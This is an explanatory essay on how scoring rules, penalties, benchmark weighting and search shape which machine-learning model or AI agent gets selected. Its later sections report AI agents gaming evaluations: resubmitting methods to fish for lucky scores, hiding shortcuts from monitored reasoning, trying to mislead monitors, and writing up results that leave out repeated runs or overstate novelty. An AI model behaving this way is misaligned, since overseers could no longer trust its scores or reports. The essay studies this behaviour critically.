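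A selector that used log loss without the correction would have rejected a very good learner because of a fault that was easy to fix. When two scoring rules seem to conflict, it is therefore worth checking whether a small change to the learner would satisfy both. The measures also agreed on a good deal. Random forests, another way of combining trees, did well on average across them, and naive Bayes, a very simple probabilistic method, did poorly. But no method was best on every problem and measure.

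### Penalties for wrong answers

A language model can also decline to answer. Suppose models A and B take a 100-question test. A right answer scores 1, a skipped question scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-p$.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | $60 - 40p$ |
| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50 | $50 - 5p$ |

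Learner A wins on accuracy, but learner B wins when the penalty $p$ for each error is more than 2/7 of a point, because then $50 - 5p > 60 - 40p$.

The penalty also determines when a model should guess. With confidence $c$ in an answer, the expected gain from giving it is $c - (1-c)p$. This is positive when

$$c > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, answering is worthwhile if a model has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, it is worthwhile only if the model is more than 50% confident, and with a penalty of 9, more than 90%. A and B tie at a penalty of 2/7, where the threshold is 2/9. This is also the accuracy of A's additional answers, since A answered 45 more questions than B and got 10 more right and 35 more wrong.

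### Does grading teach models to guess?

Language models often state invented facts with confidence, which researchers call *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that one of the causes is the usual scoring rule, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. They asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Under the usual rule, even a random date has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the zero given for "I don't know".

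Kalai and colleagues looked at how ten popular benchmarks are graded. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with invented facts. They conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination will not help much while most tests reward guessing.

The paper proposes that every question state a confidence threshold $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. This inverts the formula above. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 90% gives 9. The paper acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies between users. But if each question states its threshold, the best policy is always to answer when confidence is above $t$, so the thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary.

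This is a clever way to avoid choosing a single penalty, and it would work for a model whose confidence was always right. It works less well for ranking imperfect models. One model might do better at a threshold of 50% and another at 90%, and the winner would then depend on how many questions the test contained at each threshold. Someone still has to choose how to weight the thresholds, and this same choice separates the Brier score from log loss.

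The argument also explains only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained to imitate text would make some errors even if the text contained none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays after this initial training. Later training could correct this by teaching the model to admit ignorance, but they think the scoring rule discourages it from doing so.

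Later work has mostly extended the argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts it and adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a reward model trained on their judgements can encourage guessing even when no benchmark is involved. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) agrees that grading without penalties encourages guessing, but applies this criticism only to factual knowledge. In programming, an attempt that might not work can still be useful. A programmer can test the code, whereas someone who asks for a birthday usually cannot tell that the answer is wrong, which is a good reason to set different penalties for different tasks.

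### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis has a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, that scores the same answers in several ways. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the definitions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The *net score* is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it has a penalty of 1. The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

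$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The table shows results from autumn 2026. The first three rows use figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The entries marked ≈ follow from the others by arithmetic.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
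|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | ≈ 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈ 65% | 50% | 48 | ≈ 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 | ≈ 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ≈ 57% | 67 | ≈ 12 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon are a real example of models A and B. Opus answers more questions correctly, but Carbon scores higher once the penalty for an error reaches a little more than half a point.

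Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (a penalty of 0) and the highest net score (a penalty of 1) of all the models tested. Each model's score changes linearly with the penalty, so Fable also leads at every penalty in between. Carbon would overtake it at a penalty of about three points per error.

The hallucination rate is a poor selection criterion on its own, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. The third-lowest rate on the test, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone. The rate does show how a model behaves when it lacks an answer, and it varies widely between companies. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

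The error rate also depends on what the wrong answers are divided by. Carbon's wrong answers are 11% of the questions it did not get right, about 7% of the answers it gave and about 5% of all questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. OpenAI first announced a rate of 4.2% for Astra and changed it to 2% within hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). It also lowered the predecessor's figure from 12.2% to 9.4%. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI's figures conflict with the 51% without knowing what it counted and what it divided by.

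These results fit the argument of Kalai and colleagues, since many models guess when they lack an answer, but they do not test it, because the models differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train the same model under different scoring rules.

### Changing the reward during training

Several groups have used scoring rules that favor abstaining over guessing when confidence is low. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores $r$. Answering then has the higher expected score when confidence is above $r$, so a reward of $p/(1+p)$ for abstaining sets the same threshold as a penalty of $p$ for errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss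 of performance, especially in larger models.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) takes this approach to its limit by rewarding an admission of uncertainty as much as a right answer. The original model, Qwen3-8B, rarely abstained, but after training it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Out of every 100 questions, the trained model got about 18 right and 27 wrong, while the original got slightly more right and more than 70 wrong. A selector that ranked the two by accuracy on all questions would choose the original, but one that deducted even a tenth of a point per error would choose the trained model.

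As written, this reward makes never answering the best policy, because "I don't know" always earns full marks. The trained model still answered 45% of the questions, so something besides the reward must also have shaped its behaviour. Using the same rule to select among many models would risk choosing one that refused every question.

Proper scoring rules offer a way to reward both knowledge and honesty. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues had models state a confidence $q$ with each answer. The reward was 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability $c$ of being right, the expected reward is

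$$c - \bigl[(q-c)^2 + c(1-c)\bigr] = c^2 - (q-c)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when $q = c$, where it equals $c^2$. Since $c^2$ grows with $c$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse.

Log loss is also proper, but it would not work in the same formula. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the model honestly reports 50%, its expected reward is $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. It could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0, for a reward of 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.25, while the deliberate error still gets 0. There is therefore a mathematical reason to prefer one proper rule over another here,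 but only because the designers had already decided that they wanted right answers as well as honest probabilities.

### Counting a failure as time

When algorithms solve problems exactly, as in much of the work on algorithm selection, researchers usually compare running times. They then need a number for an algorithm that never finishes. The standard rule stops each run at a cutoff $C$ and counts a failure as $k$ times the cutoff:

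$$\text{PAR}_k(t) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } t \le C \\ k \cdot C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

PAR stands for penalised average runtime, where the average is over all the problems. Tornede and colleagues call the version with $k = 10$ the most common in algorithm selection.

Suppose the cutoff is 100 seconds and there are ten problems. A steady solver solves each problem in 90 seconds. A fast solver takes 5 seconds on nine problems and fails on the tenth.

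| Solver | Average with a failure as 200 seconds | Average with a failure as 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90 | 90 |
| Fast | 24.5 | 104.5 |

The fast solver wins if a failure counts as twice the time limit, and the steady one wins if it counts as ten times the limit. They tie at 8.55 times. The right multiple depends on how much an unsolved problem matters to the user, which can't be determined from the running times. It may matter very little to someone solving puzzles and a great deal to someone checking the design of a chip.

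Adding candidates can make the same one win under either scoring rule. A program could run the fast solver for 5 seconds and switch to the steady one if it had not finished. It would solve nine problems in 5 seconds each and the tenth in 95, for an average of 14 seconds and no failures. This combination beats both solvers under either rule. The penalty matters so much in the example only because neither solver was both fast and reliable.

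Learning algorithms can also fail, and the autoresearch comparison scored a crash at 100 and a normal run at about 1. Any large number would have ranked a crash last, but in an average over many runs, a single score of 100 would dominate the result.

### Averaging over tasks

A selector judged on many datasets also needs a rule for combining the results. A plain average gives the most influence to the datasets where errors differ most. Feurer and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the results on each dataset from 0 for the best observed to 1 for the worst. But a learner that nobody would choose can then affect which learner wins, because the worst result sets the scale.

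Suppose logistic regression and nearest neighbour have the errors shown here on two datasets.

| Learner | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Nearest neighbour | 2% | 24% | 13% |

The comparison also includes a decision tree with 40% error on the second dataset. If its error on the first dataset is 6%, the rescaled averages are 0.25 for logistic regression and 0.10 for nearest neighbour, so nearest neighbour wins. If its error there is 42%, logistic regression's average drops to 0.025 and nearest neighbour's stays at 0.10, so logistic regression wins, even though neither learner's errors have changed. Rescaling is still a reasonable way to handle unequal datasets, but anyone who uses it should check whether the ranking changes when the worst candidates are removed.

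The same issue arises within a single task that has several parts. GDP.pdf, a test of how well models read professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or about 13 each, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. A model that met 12 of 13 criteria every time would score 0% under this rule and 92% with partial credit. A model that did a third of the tasks perfectly and failed the rest completely would score about 33% either way, so the choice of rule decides which model wins. All-or-nothing scoring suits reports that will be sent out unread, while partial credit suits drafts that somebody will correct.

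### Choosing the tasks

Choosing tasks is a form of weighting, since leaving a task out gives it a weight of zero. On September 3, 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 61 on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis calculates by combining several tests. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of the index in which Astra led by 4 points, although neither model had changed. The new version added two tests of professional work, removed a science test that models had nearly mastered, gave more weight to tests with private questions and improved some of the grading.

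The firm had reasons for these changes, mainly realism and making the index harder to game. A larger revision followed in October. Artificial Analysis (2026) divided the new index equally among knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, a kind whose parameters anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12. (The best such model on the new index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released its parameters.)

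Such gaps grow partly because test designers remove questions that the best models all get right. One physics test in the index originally had 70 questions, but the new index leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both also solved the other 30, their scores on the full test would be 84% and 69%, a gap of 15 points. Removing the easy questions doesn't change the order on this test, but it gives the test more influence on the overall average, even if its official weight stays the same.

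Six models led at least one of the nine tests in the October index. Claude Opus 5.5 led overall with 58 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57. Opus was 4 points ahead on FrontierCode, a programming test, and Astra was 4 points ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. Each of these two tests counts for 15% of the index. Moving all of FrontierCode's weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would shift the difference by 1.2 points, about enough to put Astra in front.

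The index does not include cost, which many users would count. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55, costs $1.27. GPT-6.1 Sol is the better choice for anyone who would give up more than about a third of an index point to save a dollar per task.

Two careful organisations can also disagree about which model is best overall. In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's index, which combines a different set of benchmarks, puts Astra ahead by 166 to 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software engineering alone, Epoch gives Fable 5.1 a score of 167 and Astra 164. A software company and a mathematics department could both use these figures to choose a model without knowing which is better overall.

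## What happens to a score when a search optimises it

Given a scoring rule and a set of tasks, a search looks for the learner with the highest score. That learner may be the best one, or it may have scored well by chance on the validation data or by doing something that earns points without serving the score's purpose. A search may try thousands of candidates, and each one is another chance to find a misleading score.

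One can split the score of candidate $i$ into three parts:

$$S_i = V_i + G_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$V_i$ is how well the candidate serves the purpose, $\varepsilon_i$ is luck, and $G_i$ is the part of the score $S_i$ that comes from anything else. Picking the highest $S_i$ favours candidates with high values of all three. Testing the winner on new data from the same source replaces $\varepsilon_i$ with fresh luck but leaves $G_i$ unchanged.

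Suppose the labels for a spam filter come from people who press a "report spam" button, and many of them press it to get rid of newsletters they once signed up for. A filter that deletes these newsletters scores higher because it matches the labels, even though other users want to read them. Collecting ten times as many emails labelled with the same button would not reveal the problem.

### The best of a hundred equal learners

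Luck alone can produce an impressive winner. Suppose 100 learners are all truly 80% accurate, and a selector tests each of them on 400 cases. The standard deviation of a learner's measured accuracy is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02,$$

or two percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best learner will appear to score about 85%. On new cases it would score about 80%, like all the others.

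The table shows the winner's expected score for other numbers of learners and cases.

| Learners, all truly 80% accurate | Tested on 400 cases | Tested on 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 85% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 81.3% |
| 10,000 | 87% | 81.5% |

Luck inflates the best score by only about two more points when a search tries a hundred times as many learners, while testing on 25 times as many cases cuts the inflation by four fifths. A search can therefore safely compare a very large number of candidates if it has enough validation data.

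When all the learners are equally good, the inflated score is misleading but doesn't make the choice worse. Suppose instead that one of the 100 is better, with a true accuracy of 82%. With 400 cases, the search selects it only about 8% of the time, because the luckiest of the other 99 usually scores about 85%. With 10,000 cases, the search selects it about 99% of the time.

These figures assume that chance affects each learner's score independently. If all the learners are tested on the same cases, a difficult case lowers many scores at once, which does not affect the ranking. Suppose two learners are both 80% accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of cases. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points if each is tested on its own 400 cases, but 1.6 points if both are tested on the same 400.

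### Overtuning

In 1997 Andrew Ng pointed out that the model with the lowest validation error may not have the lowest true error, and proposed sometimes choosing a lower-ranked model. In 2010 Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot showed on artificial data that the validation score can keep improving while performance on new data gets worse. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) describes their evidence from real data as more limited.

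Schneider, Bischl and Feurer use the word *overtuning* for cases where a search had a better configuration in the lead and then replaced it with a worse one. Let $\lambda_t^*$ be the configuration with the best validation score after $t$ trials, and $\text{test}(\lambda)$ the true error of configuration $\lambda$. After $T$ trials, overtuning is

$$\text{test}(\lambda_T^*) - \min_{t \le T}\, \text{test}(\lambda_t^*).$$

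Suppose four configurations take the lead in turn while a user tunes a spam filter.

| Configuration in the lead | Validation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Second | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Third | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Fourth | 9.0% | 11.0% |

The search ends with an error of 11%, although it had already tried a configuration with 10%, so overtuning is one percentage point. The best configuration it tried had reduced the error by two points, from 12% to 10%, so the search lost half of that gain. Schneider and colleagues call this fraction *relative overtuning*, and describe it as severe when it is above 1, because tuning has then left the user worse off than the first configuration did. The search would still choose correctly if every validation error were two points too low, so the two-point gap between the fourth configuration's validation error and its true error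 is not itself the problem.

Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning for seven public collections of tuning runs. They set aside the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test result at any point, because the fraction is unstable there. Of the remaining runs, about 60% had no overtuning and about 10% had severe overtuning. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs and was severe in more than 15%.

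They also examined 14,400 runs of random search, each with 500 configurations, to see what makes overtuning more likely. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by almost half. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, instead of using a single validation set, cut them by more than a third. The odds were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines decision trees, as for a simple linear method. Longer searches overtuned more, though the effect levelled off.

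Overtuning also varied with the scoring rule. It was slightly more common with log loss than with accuracy, but less than half as large when it occurred.

Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. This is reassuring, because a search that adapts to its own results could in principle do much worse than the 100 learners in the example. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the danger for an AI research agent that trains a model, receives its validation score and decides what to try next. Over many rounds, the agent could fit its models to the particular cases in the validation set. In practice this seems to happen less than one might fear. Schneider and colleagues cite a large 2019 study of Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. The study found little sign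 of such overfitting, even though competitors repeatedly scored their models on the same public test data.

### Research agents that discard their best work

MLE-bench uses old Kaggle competitions to test AI agents that write machine learning code. An agent wins a medal if its final solution would have earned one against the human competitors. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measures how many medals agents lose because they have to rely on validation scores. It compares ordinary agents with hypothetical ones that could see the test score.

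| Search guided by | Final solution chosen by | Change in medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Validation score | Validation score | – |
| Validation score | Test score | 9 to 13 points higher |
| Test score | Test score | 9.4 to 16.6 points higher |

Most of the loss came from how the agents chose their final solution. For the two agents that explored most widely, making that choice by test score was enough to match an agent that had used the test score throughout. These two agents had found solutions good enough for a medal but submitted others. For two greedier agents, which always built on the best-scoring solution so far, choosing the final solution by test score closed more than 60% of the gap.

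The figures probably overstate the loss. An agent that picks the solution with the highest test score benefits partly from luck on the test data, just as the winner among the 100 equal learners benefits from luck on its 400 cases. No method that chooses without seeing the test scores could recover that part of the gap.

Toledo and colleagues also tracked one agent's scores over 24 hours. Its validation results kept improving, while its true performance levelled off and even fell slightly. They called this overfitting and suggested choosing the final solution more carefully.

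### Hidden evaluation

A follow-up study, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), found a different cause. The earlier agents had split their own data, run their own tests and reported their own scores. *AIRA2* took these tasks away from the agent. Its system splits the labelled data once, at the start, into 80% for training, 10% for the scores that guide the search, and 10% used only to choose the final solution. The agent never sees the labels in either of the smaller sets. A separate program runs each solution and gives the agent only its score.

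The table shows the system's average position among human competitors, where 100 is first place and 0 is last. Both versions use the same language model.

| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, with fixed data splits | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Reported by the agent | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Results kept improving for three days with hidden evaluation, but stopped improving after the first day without it. The advantage of hidden evaluation was 15 points at 24 hours and almost 20 at 72 hours (the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4).

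Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier agents had not memorised their validation data. If they had, choosing the final solution on data the search had never used should have helped a lot, but it made hardly any difference. They attribute the problem to noise in the evaluation. An agent that splits the data differently each time will eventually get an easy split, and the search then keeps a mediocre solution because of its lucky score. As with the two learners tested on separate cases, luck matters more than it would if the cases were shared. Some agents also wrote evaluation code with bugs that gave any solution a perfect score. One such bug can ruin a search, because no correctly scored solution can beat a perfect score.

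The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from fixed splits, hidden labels or the separate program. Together they were very effective, with the modest drawback that the system gave up a fifth of its training data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that real overfitting may still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

Hiding the evaluation prevents an agent from reading the answers or reporting a false score. It doesn't fix a measure that rewards the wrong thing, because the search can still learn by trial and error what scores well. If the labels come from the "report spam" button, for example, the evaluation would favour a filter that deletes newsletters whether or not the test emails are hidden.

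### Fresh test data

The simplest protection against luck is to score the winner again on test data. The new score is right on average, however many candidates the search has tried. The best of the 100 equal learners would drop from about 85% to about 80%, which is the accuracy the user can expect.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) show that a change chosen for its high score on a few problems can bring little improvement on others. They had the language model GPT-4o propose 96 changes to a coding agent and tested each one on 16 programming problems. On average over twelve runs, the highest-scoring change raised the agent's success rate on 100 other problems from 81.2% to only 82.8%. A further search, which scored its candidates on 48 problems, reached 87.0%. All three figures are directly comparable because they come from problems that the searches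 had not used.

Data kept fresh for the final choice can't be used for training or tuning. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2018 study of 118 datasets in which holding back an extra set for that choice made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for the search. Someone with a few hundred examples may do better with repeated cross-validation.

Test data can also serve as a fresh test only once. If a user dislikes the final result, changes the learner and tests again on the same cases, the test data have become validation data. A language model may also have been trained on the test data before the search began. Toledo and colleagues warn that their agents' models could have been trained on material about the Kaggle competitions. No way of splitting the competition data would prevent this.

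### Satisfying a check without doing what it tests

More data and better-hidden data reduce the influence of luck, but they do not help when a candidate scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The AutoML-Zero program with the answers written into it did this without intent.

Self-modifying systems have also exploited checks that people added as safeguards. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"; 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese review of research on self-improvement, reports that a variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine satisfied a check for hallucination without doing what the check was meant to test. It also reports that AIDE², an agent that rewrites another agent's code, produced speed improvements that were not real. The review concludes that hidden tests and private scoring work better than instructions not to cheat. That is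 plausible, since a search selects for whatever scores well and an instruction doesn't change the scores.

A penalty can backfire when it falls on the evidence of bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts. By accident, the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

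Anyone who had counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working well. The count had been a useful measure while nothing depended on it. Once training began to reduce it, the model could lower it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer. (Whether a model trained in this way comes to seek reward for its own sake is a separate question.)

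### Automated alignment researchers

The most detailed attempt to stop a search from exploiting its score comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and helping with disguised harmful requests.

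Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small language model for about half an hour, and received a score. The agents could read each other's results and build on them.

Each problem had between three and five benchmarks. On each benchmark $b$, a method's result was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score $s_b^0$ and a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of these shares over all $B$ benchmarks:

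$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{B} \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}\right)^{1/B}$$

Suppose one method closes 80%, 50% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks, and another closes 40% on each. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 43% to 40%. But its geometric mean is zero, because it closed none of the gap on the third benchmark, so the second method ranks higher on that measure.

Chen and colleagues added several safeguards.

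- The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions, and a separate program did the scoring.
- A method failed outright if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.
- Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the result.
- One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model. Another checked that the paper matched the code.
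- One further benchmark stayed hidden from the agents, and so did Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversations of up to five turns.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten problems, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvement carried over to larger models and, in almost every case, to the Petri audits. Nobody had used Petri to choose among these methods, so the audit results are good evidence that most of the improvement was real.

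The best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which people had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the highest of about 150 noisy results, so luck had raised it.

In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The agent's best attempt closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the agent used the Petri score to guide its search, so the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts on the same measure it was optimising. This makes it weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models.

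### What several metrics can catch

When Chen and colleagues had the agents optimise only one benchmark instead of several, the methods the agents found did not generalise. A trick that works on one benchmark is unlikely to work on several that test the same behaviour in different ways. For example, the benchmarks for harmful requests disguised the requests with role-play, rewording and an added string of text designed to confuse the model.

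Even a set of several metrics leaves out whatever none of them measures. In another test, the agents could submit only methods that an AI judge considered novel. For sycophancy, the resulting method did at least as well as the ordinary one on the benchmarks but worse on the Petri audit, a weakness that the benchmark scores alone could not have revealed. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods may have damaged untested abilities and that they do not know whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. An anchored evaluator is similarly limited outside its trusted answers.

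### Cheating by repetition

After each run, Chen and colleagues used another AI monitor to look for cheating, and found it in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent made training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its proposals. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only the repeated submissions had any success, with one reaching the top three for its problem, but none became a method that the paper reports.

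An ordinary search benefits from luck by accident, but these agents sought it out by submitting the same method repeatedly. Suppose a method truly closes 60% of the gap, and its measured result varies with a standard deviation of three points. An agent that submits it ten times can expect a best result of almost 65%.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found, so the true figure may be higher. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents and relied partly on their written reasoning. Google's experience shows that such reasoning can become less informative if training penalises what it reveals. Chen and colleagues say their agents made little effort to avoid detection, and that a model that pursued reward more strongly could manipulate the evaluation itself.

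### Epoch AI's test of invention

The same behaviour appeared in October 2026 in Epoch AI's test, where agents tried to match an unseen training technique developed by humans. Owen and Bye report that the technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

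On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from running nearly identical experiments repeatedly. After Epoch AI corrected for both, the figure fell to 15%. The method also seemed to copy older ones. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. The model reported an improvement, but that also came from repeated runs.

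Both models noted in their records that the repeated runs would falsely raise their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). In its write-up, it mentioned these runs only in passing and only for some of the measures. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its repeated runs in its write-up.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They explained the mechanisms at length but hardly acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed they had relied on it. The write-ups left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both, although Owen and Bye observe that they were not directly untrue.

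The training data for newer models probably included the human technique, so the test was no longer a clean measure of their ability to invent. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, and did not mention where its method came from. Owen and Bye think this score mostly reflects recall rather than invention.

### Human review

People found these problems by reading the agents' code, records and write-ups. No score had been set up to detect an old idea described in new terms. A reviewer who knows what a test is for can object to problems that no metric covers, so human review is the best available protection against unforeseen gaps.

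Human review is also the most expensive check. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. At the researchers' rate, one hour on each of the 1,601 methods would have cost about $240,000. In a large search, people can therefore check only the finalists, which have already been selected by score.

Reviewers can also miss things, because they depend on what an agent shows them and need time to see through a well-written account of a useless method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes ordinary peer review as a weak safeguard that is overstretched and partly random. The paper tries a stricter form of review called a *shadow evaluation*, in which agents receive the central question of a good unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade their answers. These authors have already worked on the question for months,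 so they are hard to impress with a fluent summary.

In two such evaluations, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be too hard on an answer that differs from their own. The method also requires a question that somebody has already answered well, but people would most like to use automated search on questions that don't yet have a good answer.

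## Whether the selected learner adopts the criterion that selected it

If a search has a sensible score, plenty of fresh test data and no candidates that cheat, its winner really has done well on the test cases. The winner may still behave differently on other cases, because a score reflects what a candidate did, not why. This is true of learners, the models they return and AI agents.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

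Every spam email an office has received so far came from an unknown sender and asked for money, and no real email has done either. One spam filter deletes requests for money, and another deletes mail from unknown senders. Both classify every validation email correctly, so every scoring rule ranks them equally, even one that captures exactly what the office wants. Then a spammer takes over a colleague's account and uses it to ask for money, and only the first filter catches the emails. The second also deletes the first message from a new customer.

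In a 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem *underspecification*. In one experiment they trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test images, the 50 classifiers were about 76% accurate, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. With that standard deviation, the best and worst of 50 classifiers would typically be about ten points apart.

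Those classifiers lost much of their skill on unfamiliar images. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a game-playing agent that kept its skill in unfamiliar levels but pursued the wrong goal. In training, the agent got a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to run right, which had earned as much reward in training as going for the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce its study of language models.

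### Learned optimisation

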